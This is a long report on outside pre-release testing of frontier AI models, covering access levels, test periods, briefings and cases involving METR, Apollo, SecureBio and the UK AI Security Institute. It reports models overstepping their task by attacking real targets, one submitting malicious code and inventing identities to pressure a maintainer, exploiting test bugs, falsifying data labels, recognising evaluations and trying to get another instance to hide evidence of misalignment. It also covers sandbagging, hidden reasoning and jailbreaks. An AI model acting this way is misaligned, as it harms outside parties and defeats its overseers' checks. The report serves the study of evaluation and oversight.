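That answer is fair for people who only wanted to try a new tool, because companies often give away early versions. It is weak if OpenAI also called them red teamers, since it had promised a year earlier to pay members of its network for their work on projects. The two roles also conflict, because a red teamer looks for what is wrong with a product while a creative partner helps show it at its best. A company that approves every clip will mostly end up with creative partners. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, but artists trying out a video generator probably wouldn't count as assessors.

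### When the developer says no

Developers also exclude some outside testers. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams may be the better choice where trade secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical. The public usually doesn't learn who was excluded, because a system card lists the people who tested a model and not those the company turned down, but one refusal became international news in September 2026.

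The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading developers' models before release, with their consent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, names the institute as an outside tester of its cyber abilities. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, it gave the model only to organisations in the US. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

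On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the companies were American and that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

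*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models the US wanted to review first. The companies had launched them two days before the report. Neither company would comment. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to be complying, but it is less clear what OpenAI did.

The security argument makes some sense, since whoever first gets a model that is good at finding holes in software has a chance to repair their own systems. The claim of a consistent policy is harder to accept. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute was allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though it had also been limited to selected American organisations. Perhaps US officials had finished their own checks of Mythos 5 and Astra by the time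 the institute got them.

An accident may also have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1 by making Anthropic more cautious, though the White House's request would be enough to explain the decision. During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

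The US government then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He had reportedly lobbied for the reversal.

Testing seems to have resumed. Anthropic released its next model in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, lists a section on the AI Security Institute's testing. The card came out with the model, so the institute probably had access before release. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from 1 December, covers tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Its summary doesn't give the dates of the tests.

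A government institute is the outside tester closest to an examiner that the company didn't pick, because the state hires and pays its staff. But the British institute lost access to at least one model because of a request from another country's government, and it had no legal right to insist on access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

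## Which version of the model do testers get, and for how long?

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio four versions of the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one was a pre-release version with the filters off, which scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, excluding questions it refused. Another was a helpful-only version, which SecureBio had rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance. The other two versions had safeguards. When SecureBio tested refusals, a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

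SecureBio needed several versions because no single one could show both what the model was able to do and how well its safeguards worked.

### From early snapshot to finished product

Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testing an early checkpoint leaves the developer plenty of time to act on the findings, but the model may keep improving after the tests. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had this weakness, and METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 also used an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. If testers find that an early checkpoint can do something dangerous, the final model probably can too, but it may also be able to do dangerous things that the checkpoint couldn't.

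Testing a version with partial safeguards helps find holes while there is time to close them, but once the developer closes them, the results are out of date and somebody has to check the repair. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI couldn't properly test that configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. That conclusion is slightly too strong if outside firms took part in the campaigns, but OpenAI would have picked those firms, unlike AISI's staff.

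The release candidate is the version closest to what users will get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of it, so METR didn't have to guess whether its results applied to the released model. Testers often get a slightly earlier version. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative" version of Astra. The developer judges whether a version is representative, and a tester who never sees the final one can't check that judgement.

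Some outside testers get only the released product. They test the whole system that the public uses, including filters and usage monitoring. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions. Testing at this stage also comes too late to prevent the release.

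### What deeper access adds

Several useful kinds of access still count as black-box. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions, early checkpoints, permission to switch off the filters, and access to the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it writes before it answers.

A model's reasoning can reveal whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

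A model's cheating can ruin a measurement even when testers have the right version. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. When METR counted these attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

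Testers may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning for much longer. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed them 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

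Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose that a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A black-box tester would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the developer reveals log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, the tester can work out the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to turn up. (The model could word the same dangerous advice in many ways, so this gives an estimate rather than the full risk.)

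Fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. Fine-tuning matters most when users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

Testers who attack safeguards can benefit from seeing which filter stopped them. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms this feedback on Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. The extra access may explain some of the difference, but the internal effort also used a very large amount of computing power, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the two groups attacked the same version.

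With white-box access, a tester can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or change that activity to see whether hidden behaviour appears. Researchers have used these methods on models with public weights to find dangerous abilities they had missed by prompting. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, so their value for the leading commercial models is still largely extrapolated.

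### What deeper access puts at risk

Log-probabilities can help competitors as well as testers, because researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Fine-tuning experiments produce data and techniques for getting round safeguards, which could help criminals if leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

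*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of giving outsiders access to a model into seven categories. Some concern the model itself, including theft, tampering and reconstruction of its capabilities. Others are ordinary computer security problems, such as stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. The report was published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant such access, helped fund it.

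Both papers regard the risks as manageable. A developer can let testers run grey-box and some white-box methods through an interface, so the weights never leave its servers. It can also give them accounts that expire, log what they do, or have them work in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use many of these measures. But they take up staff time, and a company about to launch a model may not have anyone to spare.

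### The AISI incident of July 2026

These lists mostly cover what people might do with their access, but in July 2026 the models themselves caused the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

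AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

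Switched-off filters were only part of the cause. The agents hadn't been told to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

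AISI wasn't the only tester with this problem. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one of its partners. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic says it is standard to run such evaluations without the usual cyber safeguards.

AISI has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and internet access now needs a specific justification. When it tested Astra for similar behaviour, it used other AI models to simulate the outside world. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The simulation put no real targets at risk, but Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.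 Simulated tests may therefore be less reliable than live ones for predicting how the model would treat real targets.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often say "access" without specifying what they mean. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each defined by testers' access to the model, the information they get about it, and the time they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
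|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning and the option to switch filters off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning, and the filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in capability |
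| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal activity and filters, and freedom to choose the goal of further training | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Even the lowest level, AL1, gives testers substantial access. It roughly matches the model access METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2, because existing legal and technical safeguards would deal with most of the added risk.

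The levels are less helpful for describing how long testers get. The paper describes AL1 testers as having too little time to repeat or design tests, yet its table gives them at least 20 business days, the same as AL2. Actual arrangements also mix the levels. The firms that attacked Astra's safeguards saw the filters' responses, which belongs to AL2, but the system card doesn't mention log-probabilities or fine-tuning. System cards would be clearer if they stated the version, the depth of access and the number of days separately.

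### How many days testers get

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected test periods published by developers and evaluators. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The figure for Astra comes from its system card.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Test period |
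|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
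| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR had the longest clearly documented access, for its work on GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The testing took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether METR kept its access until the release. GPT-4o's red teamers may have had longer, since OpenAI began giving them access about ten weeks before that model's launch, but OpenAI didn't say how long any one person had access.

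Reports differ slightly on how long outside evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that they had a week, and in another that AISI and Apollo had less. The passages of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes suggest how both could be true. AISI got an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September, seven calendar days but only five working days later. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues also give one week for the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, released earlier that year.

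In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some people testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, about twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier, so the cut didn't affect all outside testers equally.

The test periods published for 2026 are short, but they are too few to establish a trend, and they come from different testers doing different jobs. Many companies publish no test period. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 but doesn't give its length.

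### Why a short test misses things

A few days can be enough to find a flaw. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Time matters much more when testers find nothing, because they then have to work out whether they missed something.

Apollo's test of Astra shows how easily a small test can miss rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. It avoided this because OpenAI let it send many requests, so a short testing period needn't mean a small sample. But a tester with three days and an ordinary customer's request limits may only manage a small number of runs.

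Testers with a short window seldom have time to adapt a test to the model, and repeating an unsuitable test doesn't help. An agent may fail a task because it lacks a tool or because the tester's software has crashed, and either can look like inability until someone reads the logs and tries again. A new model may also need different prompts to do its best work. Extra time can also reveal that a dangerous-looking result came from a faulty test.

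Models that recognise tests take even more work to evaluate. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo had three days to test the model, with access to its reasoning for two of them. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo also had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, because it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

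Testers can decline to give a verdict if they have too little time. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it provided no formal assessment. The system card therefore lacks one, which is better than including a reassuring result that Apollo didn't believe.

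### Schedules and moving targets

Developers have practical reasons for keeping tests short. A long test period can delay a launch, and their staff have to support the testers throughout. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the test results apply to a version the developer won't release.

The fact that models change before release is a good argument against testing only an early checkpoint, but a weaker one against long access. A developer can let testers build and debug their methods on an early version, then rerun the tests on the final one. Long relationships also let testers do some of their preparation in advance. OpenAI says that the firms attacking Astra's safeguards had worked on several earlier launches and already knew the company's policies and systems. A new firm would have to spend part of a short testing window learning them.

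The final rerun still has to fit between the last change to the model and the launch. If a developer changes the safeguards days before release, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.5, it has to either delay the launch or release a version that outsiders haven't fully checked.

### Rules that set a minimum

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the clearest number. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". METR's four weeks between first access to GPT-5 and its release come to almost exactly that, but none of the later test periods in the table do.

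This doesn't prove that anyone broke the Code. The word "most" allows exceptions, and a company could argue that a narrow test needs less time. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model without specifying which kinds qualify. Signatories can follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach, and Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these options. On their reading, AL1 is the least a signatory can offer, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations.

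AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems, and it calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, the Forum recommends letting evaluators do so too. The standard is voluntary, so evaluators can cite it in negotiations but can't force a developer to follow it.

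In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days is roughly the European figure, but here it is a maximum, and the access would go to the government rather than to groups like METR or Apollo. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. That month, the government separately put temporary export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, essentially banned foreign users from both models.

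## What are testers told about the model?

OpenAI gives red teamers written instructions before they start. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these might describe the model and its existing safeguards, explain how to use the testing interface and record results, and list the risks to test first. The company describes the model only "to the extent appropriate", which gives it wide discretion over what to tell testers.

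The list comes with starting questions, such as whether the model has become more overconfident about medicine or invents more citations than before.

The interface affects what testers do. In a chat window like ChatGPT's, they tend to explore, while in a data-labelling tool they work through set tasks and produce tidier data. Some of OpenAI's testing platforms show several answers to a prompt side by side. Assessors who run a model as an agent need more technical guidance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the Codex harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work on code.

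Red teamers usually record their findings in a set format, which typically includes the conversation, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. OpenAI then decides whether the model's answer breaks its policies. If no policy covers the case, the company decides whether to write one or to change how it wants the model to behave. Testers don't always agree with the company about what is acceptable, so it helps to have their reasons in writing.

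### Open-ended and structured tests

Testers with open-ended instructions can find problems that the company didn't list, but their reports are hard to compare with one another or with results for an earlier model. Results from structured tests are easier to count, but testers are likely to miss whatever the instructions leave out.

OpenAI combined the two approaches when it tested whether GPT-5 could help plan violent attacks. It recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and encouraged them to use their own judgement about what to try. But OpenAI decided how they would compare the answers. GPT-5 and the older o3 replied to every message in parallel, with their names hidden, and the testers rated the two throughout the conversation. They judged GPT-5 the safer model 65% of the time.

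Hiding the models' names made sense because a tester who knew which model was newer might have expected it to be safer. The 65% is only a comparison, so both models could still be too dangerous. The jailbreaks testers found along the way are better evidence of whether they are.

Some testing needs a narrower brief. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. They focused on ChatGPT's connections to other services rather than on the model itself. They reported 47 findings, 10 of which were notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before release.

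### Four kinds of information

Third-party assessors often need more than a red teamer's instructions, because they have to judge the model. OpenAI says it gives them information meant for the public by default and shares non-public information when an evaluation requires it. Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer could disclose into four kinds, each with three levels of detail. The table gives an example of each.

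| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites the developer excluded | An estimate of how much dual-use material (useful for both good and harm) got past its filters | Permission to run controlled searches of the datasets |
| Deployment settings | The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message | Settings that control how the model picks its words | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
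| Internal evaluation results | A yes-or-no statement on whether any internal results conflict with the assessor's | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of the safeguards in place | How accurate the filters are, and how sure they must be before they block something | Direct access to the filters, and the prompts used to train refusals |

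Information about training data gives testers an idea of what the model may have learned. OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of gpt-oss's training data. A tester who knows this can check whether web browsing or further training gives the model the missing knowledge. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had gone beyond the minimal level on training data.

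Companies have been more open about safeguards, at least with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the British and American government institutes how their safeguards are built, which weaknesses they already knew about, and how the filters scored particular inputs.

Charnock and colleagues describe their lowest access level, AL1, as offering minimal information, yet it includes the design and performance of the filters, which the table above counts as substantial. They include these details because they read the EU's Code of Practice as requiring outside evaluators to judge how well safeguards work. A list of safeguards wouldn't be enough for that. The Code also calls for evaluators to get the system prompt, training data and past test results, but only where appropriate to the risk and the method.

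Charnock and colleagues suggest that more detailed information could partly make up for a short test by helping evaluators put their results in context faster, if they have time to read it.

### What does it mean when a model doesn't help?

Suppose a biologist asks an unreleased model to find the mistake in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. She tries 40 times with different wordings, and each time she gets generalities or a short refusal. If she knows nothing else about the setup, she may suspect that the model lacks the knowledge. That would be reassuring, because criminals who stole the model or got round its safeguards wouldn't gain much.

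The developer then shows her the system prompt, which tells the model to discuss pathogens only in general terms. The model may have known the solution and answered vaguely because it was following instructions, so her failures are now much weaker evidence about what it knows. To find out more, she would have to repeat the test without that instruction.

Next she learns that a filter checks every answer and replaces anything dangerous with a refusal. Some of the refusals she saw may have come from the filter, which would have hidden what the model wrote. Her 40 attempts therefore tested the whole system and produced nothing useful. If those attempts were independent and typical of how people ask, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar attempts would succeed. That estimate doesn't cover attackers who try to get round the filter.

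Finally, the developer shares its own results with the filter and the restriction switched off. The model found the mistake in 30 of 40 attempts, so it has the dangerous ability, and the biologist failed because the safeguards worked. She should try to get past the safeguards next. If the model had succeeded only once in 40 attempts, her first guess would look roughly right, and a flaw in the filter would matter less.

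She still depends on the developer for that last figure. If its staff wrote poor prompts or used a version trained to refuse, one success in 40 could also be a false negative.

Something similar happened with GPT-5, which SecureBio tested on long written design tasks and on tasks that required it to work as an agent. OpenAI reports that the version with safeguards refused every prompt. Those refusals hid how much the model's ability varied between tasks. The helpful-only version did much better than experienced humans on some of the agent tasks, but on one that involved automating a lab procedure, it scored 0.15, against a human baseline of 0.22.

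### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, and found little sign that the model was underperforming on purpose. Both findings could have been wrong for reasons only OpenAI's staff would know, so METR asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". OpenAI summarised some of its answers in the system card.

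One concern was that training had made the test results misleading. METR had relied partly on GPT-5's written reasoning, which is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it. OpenAI answered that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

METR also wanted to rule out a sudden jump in the model's ability to deceive testers or sabotage research. OpenAI said that the abilities METR had measured matched the trend expected from growth in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods). It also said it knew of no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.

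OpenAI also compared METR's results with its own. It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core findings, and no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. If one had existed, the estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes could have been far too low.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or to spread on its own. It said the background information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations.

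These answers were attestations, so METR had to rely on OpenAI being honest and on OpenAI's staff knowing the truth. An assurance that there is no known contrary evidence covers only what the people answering knew, so even an honest company can give a wrong answer. When METR later asked Anthropic for similar assurances, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make reasoning harder to monitor.

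The public can check even less, because the published report leaves out the checklist's specific wording, as Lucas Sato of METR wrote. He added that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. A specific written answer is still useful, because somebody at the company has to find out what is true before giving it, and later events can show that it was false.

By June 2026 METR was getting a fuller briefing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought it was a good sign that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. But if a future model shows much less of it, the model may have become better behaved or may have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR says a traditional evaluation before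 release can't determine which, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The gpt-oss review

The gpt-oss reviewers had to judge OpenAI's own attempt to make the model dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining the model on biology tasks with web browsing and on practice computer security challenges. OpenAI wanted to know whether this could bring the model to "High", a danger level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

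The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists what the reviewers METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang were given. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test setup, and had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. They also read transcripts of test runs, but these came from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini.

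According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and would improve either the tests or the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that test could strongly influence whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and reran all the models. It added procedures with deliberate errors to the retraining data and created another test from procedures that weren't available online. It also began reporting refusals separately from other failures, which addresses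 the biologist's problem in the example above.

OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three of the urgent recommendations. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from its danger thresholds because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same safety signal. Another was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and use the best one. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain from repeating all of them this way.

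The briefing left out the thresholds. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". OpenAI later said that it had pre-registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry (set before it saw the results), but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. So although METR could help improve the measurements, it couldn't check the standard that OpenAI compared them with.

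OpenAI and METR disagree about whether this request was met. Agarwal and colleagues list clarified criteria among the changes OpenAI made, while METR considers the request only partly addressed. This probably explains why OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted and METR counts eight.

The reviewers' role also didn't include repeating the retraining, so they couldn't tell whether a more skilful attempt would have produced a more dangerous model. But SecureBio ran its own tests on a retrained version, which gave OpenAI's biology results some outside confirmation. SecureBio found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, but weaker than o3.

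### Anthropic's staff survey

In 2026 an unpublished briefing helped METR find an error in a safety report that Anthropic had published that February. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

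According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from 6 March onwards Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. METR could also question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

METR already had unpublished material from reviewing Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. For that review, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic says it cuts text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it.

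The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

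METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. It also saw that the survey included a question about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have led people to give lower estimates.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence wasn't enough to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence was stronger than the survey, but some of it became available only after the model was released.

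METR did not verify Anthropic's view that AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate this deeply. METR also saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it couldn't judge for itself whether Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it had no reason to think so.

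## Do testers work better when they are kept uninformed?

METR found the mistake in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic let it see unpublished material and question staff. Someone checking a company's reasoning clearly works better with more information. This is less clear for someone looking for dangers the company hasn't thought of.

A developer may keep testers uninformed so that its own assumptions don't steer their search and they behave more like real attackers or users. It may also want to prevent leaks. Testers are told little in either case, so outsiders can't easily distinguish the two motives until they see what the developer does after the test. If it withheld information only to improve the test, it can now explain everything, and would probably learn more by letting the tester try again. If it still won't explain, it is protecting something. Knowing the release conditions that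 Nathan Labenz asked about would hardly have changed which prompts he tried on GPT-4, so OpenAI's refusal to discuss them looks like protection.

### The case for a fresh look

A briefing mostly covers what the developer already suspects. Testers who follow it closely will confirm or rule out those suspicions and may not look much further. For example, nobody could have instructed testers to check whether GPT-4o would imitate a user's voice until someone had heard it do so.

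In 2025 OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for biological misuse, told it how the safeguards worked, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. OpenAI points out in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that real attackers have none of these advantages, and that AISI found some failures that malicious users would be much less likely to come across. A test like this therefore overstates how easily a stranger could break a company's product.

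Knowledge can also hinder testers when the danger comes from beginners. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends that tests of what an inexperienced person could do with a model reflect that person's limited experience, for instance by taking prompts from recorded conversations with such people. An expert who has read the safeguards' design would find it hard to ask the questions a beginner would ask.

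An outside tester may have only a week, while attackers can take months and may number in the thousands. This weakens the argument that keeping testers uninformed makes a test more realistic, because a briefing partly makes up for the missing time. A developer could also treat an attack by well-informed testers as a safety margin, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect. Neither OpenAI nor AISI concludes that testers should generally know less.

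### The case for keeping secrets

The best argument for withholding information to protect it is that a developer can't take it back after sharing it. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know. If each of the 41 testers OpenAI thanked for their work on GPT-4 had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34%.

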